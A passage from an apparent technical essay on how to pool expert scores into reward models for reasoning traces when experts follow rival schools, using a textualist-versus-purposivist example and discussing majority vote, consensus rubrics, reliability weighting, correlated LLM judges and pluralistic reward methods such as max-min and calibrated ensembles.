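One way to avoid this problem is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the result. Under this premise-based procedure, the defendant in the contract case is liable, and scoring whether the conclusion follows from the premises has the same effect. The procedure disregards the majority's view of the conclusion. It also requires agreement about which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that nothing marks a claim as a premise. Rival schools are especially likely to disagree about this. A purposivist may be more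 certain that the ambulance is allowed in the park than of any definition of "vehicle", and may adjust the definition to fit. A strict textualist starts from the definition and accepts whatever conclusion follows.

The conclusion-based procedure, in which judges vote only on the conclusion, finds the defendant not liable. It amounts to an outcome reward and discards the judges' reasons. Judges 2 and 3 form the majority, but one thinks the contract was valid and unbroken, while the other thinks it was invalid and the defendant did what it forbade. A model trained on their shared answer would learn nothing about which of them to follow.

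The group could also adopt one judge's views entirely, which is coherent but ignores the other judges, or accept only claims with overwhelming support. List and Pettit report that a group judging k claims avoids contradiction if it accepts only those backed by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. Support must exceed two-thirds for three claims and 90% for ten, so the group would have no view on many steps of a long trace.

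Few people have measured how often the paradox occurs. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) finds it in a US Supreme Court case about a coerced confession, but *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox matters much in practice. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001), List calculated its probability under different assumptions. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views, the probability is 9% with three judges and approaches 25% in very large groups. If nearly all judges hold one of the three views in the table, in equal proportions, it is 22% with three judges, 62% with 11 and 91% with 31. If those three views belonged to three schools of equal size, adding experts would make the paradox more likely.

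The paradox cannot occur when there are only two schools and neither has internal disagreement. The larger school wins every disputed step, so the pooled standard is the same as that school's own standard, which is consistent.

### A school with four votes in ten

Suppose six textualist lawyers and four purposivist lawyers score the textualist and purposivist traces from the example of the ambulance in the park. Each lawyer gives 1 to their own school's trace and 0 to the other. The traces are equally good in every respect on which the schools agree.

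| Pooling rule | Textualist trace | Purposivist trace | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | The textualist trace |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | The textualist trace |
| Keep only agreed criteria | Same score | Same score | Neither |
| Drop disputed answers | No score | No score | Neither |
| Weight by estimated reliability | Close to 1 | Close to 0 | The textualist trace |

Under majority vote, the reward on the disputed steps would be the same if the developer had never hired the four purposivists. Choosing a single winner can also hide that experts would accept more than one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to say separately whether each of three responses to a question was acceptable, with three people judging each question. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more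 judges, so choosing one winner would discard a response that most judges accepted. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of rival viewpoints than it looks. The participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded responses reflected a coherent outlook. The study's method would still be useful with experts. A textualist asked to pick the better trace will pick the textualist one, but might say that both are competent legal reasoning.

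In this example, taking the mean of the scores has the same effect on training as a majority vote, though the mean seems fairer because it includes the minority's scores. Group relative policy optimization turns the two scores into +1 and −1 whether they start as 0.6 and 0.4, as 1 and 0 under a majority vote, or as 0.51 and 0.49.

The mean behaves differently when experts give partial credit. Under the two invented rubrics for the ambulance, textualists gave the textualist trace 1.00 and the purposivist trace 0.35, while purposivists gave them 0 and 0.85. If textualists made up 55% of the panel, the textualist trace would average 0.55 and the purposivist trace 0.575, so the minority would win. The textualists lose because their rubric is more generous to the other side. A developer who used the mean would therefore reward a school for giving its rivals nothing, as well as for having more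 members. The result may also match nobody's standard, as would have happened if Jafari and colleagues had averaged their three psychiatrists' scores.

### Why 0.6 against 0.4 does not give a 60/40 mix

One might hope that a model trained on mean scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would reason like a textualist 60% of the time and like a purposivist 40% of the time. It wouldn't. Let x be the share of its traces that are textualist. Its average reward is

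$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

The combined score rises steadily with x, so the best policy is to write the textualist trace every time, which scores 0.60. A 60/40 mix scores 0.52.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

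$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes trace $y$, $R(y)$ is the trace's reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The symbol $\propto$ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. If the starting model writes the two traces equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the textualist trace gets a weight of $e^{6}$ and the purposivist trace a weight of $e^{4}$. The ratio is $e^{2}$, about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model writes the textualist trace 88% of the time and the purposivist trace 12%.

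| Strength of the penalty | Textualist traces | Purposivist traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.49 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A 60/40 mix appears only at a strength of about 0.49, and matching a panel that split differently would take a different strength. The mix also depends on the starting model. If that model already wrote the textualist trace 80% of the time, a strength of 0.1 would raise that to 97%.

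These figures use the mean scores without rescaling. Group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation, which widens the gap between the two traces from 0.2 to at least 2. With a penalty of 0.1, the purposivist share would then fall almost to zero.

Real training may narrow the range of answers further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is small, a model tends to settle on fewer and fewer acceptable answers, because repeating one good answer is easier to learn than reproducing a range of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer. Once the model writes the textualist trace 60% of the time, the adjusted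 rewards are 0.6/0.6 and 0.4/0.4, which both equal 1, so training doesn't shift the model further.

That method would deliver the 60/40 mix, but it would also keep poor answers in proportion to their scores, so a third trace that averaged 0.1 would make up about 9% of the output. And a user who asks about the ambulance would get one school's answer, chosen at random, without learning that there is another.

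### Keeping only what everyone accepts

A developer could avoid taking sides by using only criteria that all the experts support. HealthBench Consensus does something similar with physicians. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses language models instead. For each of 5,166 questions, most of them medical, three models from different companies independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and grouped those that meant the same thing. A criterion was kept only if all three models had proposed it.

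On a sample of only 17 questions, two medical experts who did not know where the criteria came from each judged 99.3% of the agreed criteria to be clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. When used as a reward, the agreed criteria raised a small model's score on the hard version of HealthBench to 32.71, compared with 26.02 for the best set from a single model. The average over six medical tests rose only from 48.93 to 49.26, and the score for following instructions fell to 45.29, compared with more than 80 for every single-model set. Zhu and colleagues later recovered much of that loss by comparing answers in pairs when their rewards were tied. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

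They also warn that requiring unanimity can exclude a useful criterion that only one or two models identified. With rival schools, it would systematically exclude the criteria they disagree on. The textualist criterion about ordinary meaning and the purposivist criterion about the law's aim would both disappear, even if one school had 95% of the experts, because the other 5% could veto its standards. The remaining criteria would be ones that any competent lawyer accepts, such as quoting the rule correctly.

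This treats the schools equally, but the trained model may still favor one of them. If the two ambulance traces get the same score, training pushes toward neither, and the model keeps whatever habit it had. A model that reasoned like a textualist 80% of the time before training would probably continue to do so, even though no expert chose that figure.

### Dropping the answers in dispute

A developer can also keep all the criteria and leave out the answers on which the judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* with a method called RaRE. Two language models rate each answer against the same rubric. If their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the program replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group. Training then subtracts the group average, which leaves zero, so the model being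 trained learns nothing from the disputed answer. RaRE also gives more weight to a judge that is more certain of its rating, based on the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating.

On HealthBench, a model trained on the average of two judges' scores reached 0.307, lower than the 0.338 from training with the better judge alone. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. The full method, with a different pair of judges, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412 against 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

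The gains in medicine are promising but may be less secure than they appear. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues varied the threshold on a smaller set of questions, dropping no answers gave 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273 and dropping 5% gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason for 2% to do worse than both none and 5%, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the improvement. The reported margins of error for HealthBench come from resampling the test questions, so they don't account for those differences.

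The two judges in RaRE shared a rubric, so much of their disagreement was presumably error. With judges from rival schools, the same rule would remove the traces that commit to a method. Suppose a textualist judge and a purposivist judge score four traces. The textualist trace gets 1 and 0, the purposivist trace gets 0 and 1, and the rule drops both. A careful trace that explains both readings without choosing gets 0.7 from each judge, and a careless one gets 0.2 from each. Training would favour the careful trace and teach the model to explain the dispute without deciding it. That may be the best answer for a student, but a court that has to rule on the ambulance needs an answer that chooses a reading.

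A larger panel would drop even more cases, because RaRE measures disagreement by the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. One dissenter among ten experts would be enough to exclude a case. The dissenter is sometimes right, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues caution that the rule could discard cases where one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses.

### Weighting experts by their reliability

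A developer might want to give less weight to experts who make more mistakes, but they are hard to identify without an answer key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used method for this problem in 1979. In outline, it starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each expert's error rate against that guess. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the experts with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

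This works well if the errors are independent, because careful experts tend to agree with each other and careless ones do not. But members of a school also agree with each other. Suppose the ten lawyers judge 100 steps, agree on 50, and split six to four by school on the rest. The method begins with the majority's answers, which the six textualists match every time. The four purposivists match them on only 50 steps, as often as someone tossing a coin. The simplest version of the method, which uses one error rate for each expert, then gives their votes no weight. If the schools disagreed on only 20 steps, the purposivists would keep some weight but would still be outvoted on every disputed step. The developer would see four lawyers with a 20% error rate and might not hire them again.

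Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and reverse the votes of experts who seem to be consistently wrong. Experts compare two attempts at a task and say which is better. The method learns a reward $R$ and, for each expert $k$, a level of trust $\alpha_k$:

$$P(\text{expert } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)\big)$$

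The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If trust is positive, the expert tends to prefer the attempt with the higher reward. If trust is near zero, the expert's choices look random and barely affect the reward. If trust is negative, the expert tends to prefer the attempt with the lower reward, so the method counts each choice as evidence for the attempt the expert rejected.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with simulated experts. In one task, a robot had to sweep an object into a hole, with three reliable experts and one who always gave the reverse of the right preference. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with their method, while its success rate stayed near zero with the ordinary method, which trusts every expert equally. An expert who is reliably wrong provides useful information, and in most of their comparisons, a reversed expert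 helped more than a random one.

The data alone cannot show which side is right, because reversing the reward and everyone's trust at once leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. The result therefore depends on which side has the majority. In 200 simulated trials with three reliable experts and one adversary, the method found the right direction for the reward every time. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it got the direction wrong every time and learned to reverse the reliable expert's judgments.

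These experts were either right, random or perverse, and none followed a different but defensible standard. The effect on a consistent minority school probably depends on which traces the experts compare. When an adversary in the simulations gave reversed answers only 25% or 50% of the time, its trust ended near zero or slightly positive. A school that agrees with the majority on most comparisons would therefore lose influence without having its votes reversed. But a developer who wanted to learn about the dispute might choose mostly traces on which the schools differ. If they differed on 70 comparisons out of 100, the minority's trust would probably turn negative.

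Because each expert has a single level of trust, the method would also reverse the purposivists' votes on the 30 comparisons on which everyone agrees. If a purposivist preferred an accurate citation to an invented one, the method would count this as evidence for the invented one. The textualists' votes would outweigh it, but the developer would be paying four qualified lawyers for advice and treating it as evidence for the opposite.

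### Nine judges with about two votes

Language models now do much of the scoring, and panels of them are cheaper than panels of experts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, then calculated how strongly the models' errors went together. This formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

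$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. More judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their errors independently. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. The Dawid and Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority, at 70.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different developers helped little, as the three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different developers.

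Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

This weakens any rule that treats agreement among language models as a sign that the experts would agree. The three models in *ConRub-Med* could all propose a criterion because they learned it from the same textbooks, and the two judges in RaRE could both miss a purposivist's objection. If most language models lean toward one school, their unanimous agreement would show only that they share that leaning. Kohli's task did not involve schools, so how far models lean this way is still unknown.

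The opinions of human experts from the same school are also correlated, by definition, on the questions that divide the schools. The six textualists on the panel of ten provide six opinions about whether a trace is careless but only one about whether purpose matters. The 60/40 split is little evidence of textualism's merits or even its popularity. If a profession were evenly divided, a panel of ten chosen at random would still have a majority for one school about three times in four.

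### When disagreement is error

The case for pooling is strong when experts are trying to answer the same question and sometimes get it wrong. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each expert is right 65% of the time, a majority of three is right 72% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 85% of the time. Averaging has a similar advantage because independent errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

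List extends this reasoning to conclusions that depend on several steps, which gives a developer a reason to pool scores for steps as well as answers. Suppose a contract was valid and the defendant broke it, and each judge has a 65% chance of being right about each point. A single judge is right about both only 42% of the time, so most judges will probably reject liability. If 11 judges vote on the conclusion, they reach the correct verdict about 30% of the time, compared with about 72% if they vote on each point separately.

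If at least one premise is false, voting on the conclusion is at least as likely as voting on the premises to produce the right verdict, though sometimes by accident. But List, building on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, shows that voting on the premises is always at least as good at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons, which is what a process reward is meant to encourage.

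Much of the disagreement among doctors looked like this kind of error, or at least did not divide them by school. A majority vote is a sensible way to produce a label when pathologists using the same guideline grade the same slide differently, or when physicians who accept a HealthBench criterion disagree about whether a reply meets it. Even in these cases, pooling removes only the errors that the experts don't share.

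A single trace can need both treatments. In the church case, experts from either school can misread the records of Congress, so pooling their scores for that step should improve accuracy. For the inference from what Congress wanted to what the law covers, the developer has to choose a school or keep a separate score for each.

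## Can a reward model keep the schools apart?

A pluralistic reward model represents several standards of judgment instead of one pooled standard. A developer who keeps a separate score for each school must still decide what behavior to train with those scores. The trained model could explain every school's view, follow whichever school the user names, or vary its school from answer to answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave these three aims names and definitions that much later work uses.

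### Three aims

*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. An Overton-pluralist model would explain that the ambulance must stay out of the park if "vehicle" is read in its ordinary meaning, but may enter if the rule is read according to its aim. If Japanese and Western pathologists differ on a bowel growth, the model would give both diagnoses.

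*Steerable pluralism* means faithfully following a standpoint that someone has chosen. Sorensen and colleagues' examples include philosophical and political schools of thought. A hospital in Osaka could ask for a diagnosis by Japanese criteria, and a lawyer appearing before a textualist judge could ask for a textualist argument.

*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as some population gives it. If 60% of lawyers would admit the ambulance, the model would admit it in 60% of its answers. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a profession, but it is a poor way to treat a patient because the diagnosis would depend on chance.

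Each aim leaves a decision to the developer. An Overton model can create false balance if it presents a fringe view as one of several reasonable ones. The developer must also choose which standpoints a steerable model may adopt and which population a distributional model should copy. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three aims take too little account of how people organize and contest their values. It adds that power and institutional position shape the spread of views. In medicine, for example, the spread of published opinion depends partly on who sits on guideline committees.

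The same three aims can apply to the rubric as well as to the answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) suggests applying them to a rubric that scores whether a model has good reasons for revising an answer. A conservative rubric would accept only revisions that cite peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one would also accept those that cite lived experience. One conversation would then have two scores, and the gap between them would be informative. Doctors who disagree about whether a patient's account can outweigh a trial would need a similar scheme.

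### A reward model for each school

The most direct method is to train one reward model on the textualists' judgments and another on the purposivists'. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different tastes and trained one model on everyone's choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance.

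If nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to, a program can try to infer it. It starts with two reward models and assigns each person to the one that better predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it and repeats both steps. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated users drawn equally from two groups, and after the fourth round every user was in the right group.

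The test was easier than the real problem because the program was given the number of groups, two, and GPT-4 had been told what each group should prefer. The method always returns as many groups as the developer asks for, so a developer who asked for two would get two "schools" even from 60 lawyers who differed only in their personal quirks.

### Serving the worst-served school

Separate reward models don't settle how to train a single language model. Chakraborty and colleagues use a max-min objective, which makes the worst-served group as well off as possible:

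$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $r_u(y)$ is group $u$'s reward for the response $y$. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model toward that group's preferences.

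Under the two invented rubrics for the ambulance, if the model writes the textualist trace a share $x$ of the time and the purposivist trace otherwise, the textualists' average reward is $1.00x + 0.35(1-x)$ and the purposivists' is $0.85(1-x)$. Ignoring the penalty, the lower average is highest at $x = 1/3$, where both are about 0.57. The textualists get only a third of the traces because their rubric gives the other side partial credit, so max-min, like the mean, puts a school at a disadvantage for giving such credit. But if another trace explained both readings and earned 0.7 from each school, the model would always write that one.

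The formula doesn't depend on how many experts each school has, so a school with 5% of the profession gets the same protection as one with 95%. This is why the method appeals to minority schools, though whether every minority deserves that protection is a separate question.

A more technical problem is that max-min compares the schools' scores directly. Reward models usually learn from choices between pairs of responses, and their predictions of those choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward from the purposivist reward model would change none of its predictions, but it would make the textualists appear the worst served, whatever responses the model being trained wrote. Marks on a fixed scale have a similar weakness, because a strict school gives lower marks and so looks badly served. On boundaries, for example, max-min would mostly have trained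 the model to please psychiatrist C, by far the strictest of the three. A developer would have to put the schools' scores on a common scale before applying max-min.

In the experiments, max-min helped the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare trained models' answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts. In one pair of simulated groups, a model trained with a single reward model, which had learned from ten times as much majority data as minority data, won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's taste and 45.1% by the minority's. The max-min model won 57.5% and 60.0%. With only 50 prompts, the smaller differences mean little. *MPO* (2025) adds that this kind of training tends to be unstable because the objectives compete, and that it takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

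### A small ensemble that matches the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to identify groups at all. They learn a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, and require the weights to match how people divide. For a pair of responses, the ensemble's predicted share of people who prefer $y_1$ is

$$\hat{p}(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big]$$

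The term in brackets is 1 if reward function $j$ ranks $y_1$ higher and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The calibration error is the average squared difference between $\hat{p}$ and the share of annotators who preferred $y_1$. With six textualists and four purposivists, two reward functions weighted 0.6 and 0.4 would have an error of zero. A single function that always matched the textualists would have an error of $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$.

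Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward functions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one by adding reward models one at a time. They train each new model to reduce the remaining error, then readjust all the weights.

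They tested this on four collections of comparisons between responses: three with human annotators and one, PersonalLLM, with scores from models. The smallest had 3,217 pairs and the largest 263,256. In all four, an ensemble of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward function that always picks a side could achieve. The improvement levelled off at about six models. The comparison favours the ensemble, because an ordinary reward model can also predict a 60% split, which would score well on this measure. But that model would still train only one language model, whereas each member of the ensemble can train its own. A developer could then show the user the answers from all the language models, let the user choose one model, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three aims.

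Calibration is weak at keeping schools apart because it preserves only the split on each comparison. Suppose half of a group of lawyers would admit the ambulance and half would admit the truck for the war memorial. The group could be half purposivists, who would admit both, and half textualists, who would admit neither. Or each lawyer could admit one and refuse the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same splits, so their method looks for any ensemble that fits. In this example, it could return two reward functions that match the splits perfectly but follow a method that no lawyer in the group holds.

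Recording which lawyer gave each judgment would distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues deliberately do without such records, partly because people with the same recorded traits often disagree and small groups provide little data. These reasons are good when the subject is taste, but weaker when the groups have stated rules of evidence, as the two schools of pathologists do.

### Shared components with personal weights

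Schools also agree about a great deal, and separate reward models waste that agreement by learning it twice. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses an approach that represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared components:

$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,v_k(y)$$

The components $v_k$ are the same for everyone, and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that person $n$ gives to component $k$. Suppose there are three components: quoting the rule accurately, relying on ordinary meaning, and relying on the rule's aim. A textualist might have weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and a purposivist 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A trace that quotes accurately and relies only on the aim would earn 0.4 from the textualist and 1.0 from the purposivist. Judgments from both schools would help train the component for accurate quotation. Freedman also allows negative weights, so a strict textualist could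 give a trace a lower score because it appeals to the aim.

Some evidence suggests that people's standards overlap this much. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), users developed their own rubrics for writing and data visualization. A criterion counted as shared if more than 60% of the other users' rubrics covered it. On average, 67.9% of a user's writing criteria and 70.7% of their visualization criteria were shared. The rest were personal, such as one expert's preference for enumeration and another's avoidance of it.

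Once the components exist, the program has to learn only a few weights to add an expert. In Freedman's experiment, the experts were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries who gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as equality, loyalty and purity. The estimated rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true rewards 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st.

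But Freedman specified the six components by hand. The result shows that a program can find people's weights when it already has the right components, but not that a model trained on lawyers' judgments would learn a component for purpose. Without such a component, no choice of weights could represent a purposivist.

Freedman's system also combines the personal rewards in the end. A jury of 30 reward models ranks the possible responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Four voting rules chose the same response in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jurors came from all three centuries. If textualists and purposivists sat on the same jury, the choice of voting rule could therefore decide the answer. An advantage over a pooled reward model is that anyone can inspect the votes.

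### A reward with a spread

A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree about a response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The chance that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s^2(y_1) + s^2(y_2)}}\right)$$

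where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ changes nothing in this formula, so choices between pairs can't reveal how large the spread really is. Fang and colleagues fix this with two quality thresholds, called anchors. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. The only bell curve that fits has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

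Researchers trained reward models on four collections of comparisons in which annotators had disagreed. For models trained on one collection, MultiPref, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 71.7% with an ordinary reward model and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, the ordinary model scored 59.3%, and the two versions with anchors from language-model judges scored lower, at 56.3% and 58.2%. All the anchor labels came from an outside reward model or a language model, so some of the gain on the first benchmark may come from information that the ordinary model lacked.

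The spread of the ratings shows that experts disagree, but not which experts prefer which trace. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of textualists and purposivists, and each expert gives 1 to the trace that follows their own school and 0 to the other. Both traces then have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the reward model can't tell them apart.

Fang and colleagues also got better answers by picking responses by a low percentile of the reward, which penalizes a wide spread. With rival schools, this would favor bland traces. At the tenth percentile, each of the two ambulance traces would score $0.5 - 1.28 \times 0.5 = -0.14$, so a mediocre trace that everyone scored 0.4 would beat both. The spread is more useful for flagging cases that need a person's attention.

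### Half of one argument and half of another

All these methods began with preferences about whole responses, where mixing tastes is often harmless. In a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the max-min model wrote reviews that were both cheerful and short. An argument can't always combine two schools' standards, because one school's step may rule out the other's.

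The following example is invented. A trace about the ambulance has two steps:

1. Only the ordinary meaning of the words counts, not the aim of the rule, and an ambulance is a vehicle.
2. The aim of the rule is safety, so the ambulance may enter.

A textualist accepts step 1 and rejects step 2, while a purposivist does the opposite. No lawyer should accept both, since step 2 relies on what step 1 excluded. The table compares this hybrid with traces that each follow one school throughout. The last two columns show the results when the most favourable school scores each step and when one school must score the whole trace.

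| Trace | Textualist's marks | Purposivist's marks | Best school for each step | Best school for the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textualist throughout | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Purposivist throughout | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hybrid | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In symbols, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{s}\, r_s(t) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{trace}} = \max_{s}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_s(t)$$

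where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_s(t)$ is the mark that school $s$ gives to step $t$. They differ only in whether the program chooses the school before or after adding up the marks. If the three traces form a group in group relative policy optimization, the first reward gives all of them an advantage of 0, so training does nothing to discourage the hybrid. The second gives the coherent traces +0.71 each and the hybrid −1.41.

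Having one school score the whole trace is better, but averaging the step scores barely penalizes a single step borrowed from another school in a long trace. If nine of ten steps follow the scoring school, the trace still scores 0.9. Multiplying the step probabilities instead, with 0.95 for each accepted step and 0.10 for each rejected one, gives that trace 0.06, compared with 0.60 for one that follows the school throughout.

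Some mixtures deserve full marks because they follow a consistent rule, such as starting with the text and turning to purpose only where the text is unclear. Several of the 42 federal judges described hybrid methods of their own. To reward a trace that follows such a rule, the developer would have to add the rule as another school. Each addition also makes it easier for a muddled trace to match one of the schools.

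Using the highest score from any school also lets the model choose the school, and it may settle on whichever is easiest to satisfy. To train a model that can be steered toward a particular school, the developer would instead name a school in each training question and use only that school's score.

*Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published method to this. Its reward model reads a user's stated preference, the question and the steps so far, then writes a criticism of the next step and scores that step. Replacing the user's preference with a school's standards would produce the kind of reward needed here. But no experts were involved in the scoring. Language models playing a council of advisers produced the reasoning, and another language model criticized and scored each step. The benefit was also small,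 at three or four of the 300 test cases. Headline accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 83.7% for ordinary group relative policy optimization and 83.3% for imitation alone.

Medical step rewards have the opposite limitation. *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step a model takes as it searches for and applies medical evidence, but it uses a single rubric drawn from evidence-based medicine (ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess). It has no separate rubric for doctors who give more weight to the patient's own account. None of the pluralistic methods described here has been tried on reasoning steps scored by experts from known rival schools.

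### Can experts supply the data?

Anyone trying to keep the schools apart would first need to know which one each expert follows. Asking the experts is simplest, but they may qualify the label, as the federal judges did. Inferring schools from scores requires many experts to judge the same cases, and the HealthBench physicians had too few cases in common.

Experts who share a school also differ, and one response is to model each expert separately. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, using 3,109 scores that technical and business experts gave to 307 product ideas. A language model predicted an expert's score after seeing up to nine examples, either from that expert's earlier scores or from other experts' scores. The expert's own examples improved predictions more for most of the qualities scored and most model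 sizes.

Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how strict each expert is. In one case, the expert and the personalized judge both gave an idea 2 for innovation, while the other judge gave it 4, though the two judges described the idea in similar terms. Strictness can't explain all of the improvement, because on five of six qualities the personalized judge was also better at picking the ideas in the upper half of each expert's own ranking.

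Hirota and colleagues also compared the reasons the judges wrote. When two experts agreed more in their scores, their personalized judges tended to write more similar reasons, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was near zero for the other judges. This is modest evidence that a few examples convey something about how an expert thinks. But language models wrote the reasons, so we don't know whether the experts would recognize them as their own.

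A cheaper approach is to ask experts to describe their standards and write a rubric for each school from the answers, but such descriptions can make a model worse at matching the experts' scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model score business proposals as each of nine experts did. One method was model editing, which inserts new information by changing selected numbers inside the model. They first inserted each expert's professional background and a few scored examples, then added the expert's own account of the scoring criteria. Adding this account lowered accuracy for seven experts, made no difference for one and raised it for one. For the worst affected, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' explanations of particular scores didn't solve the problem.

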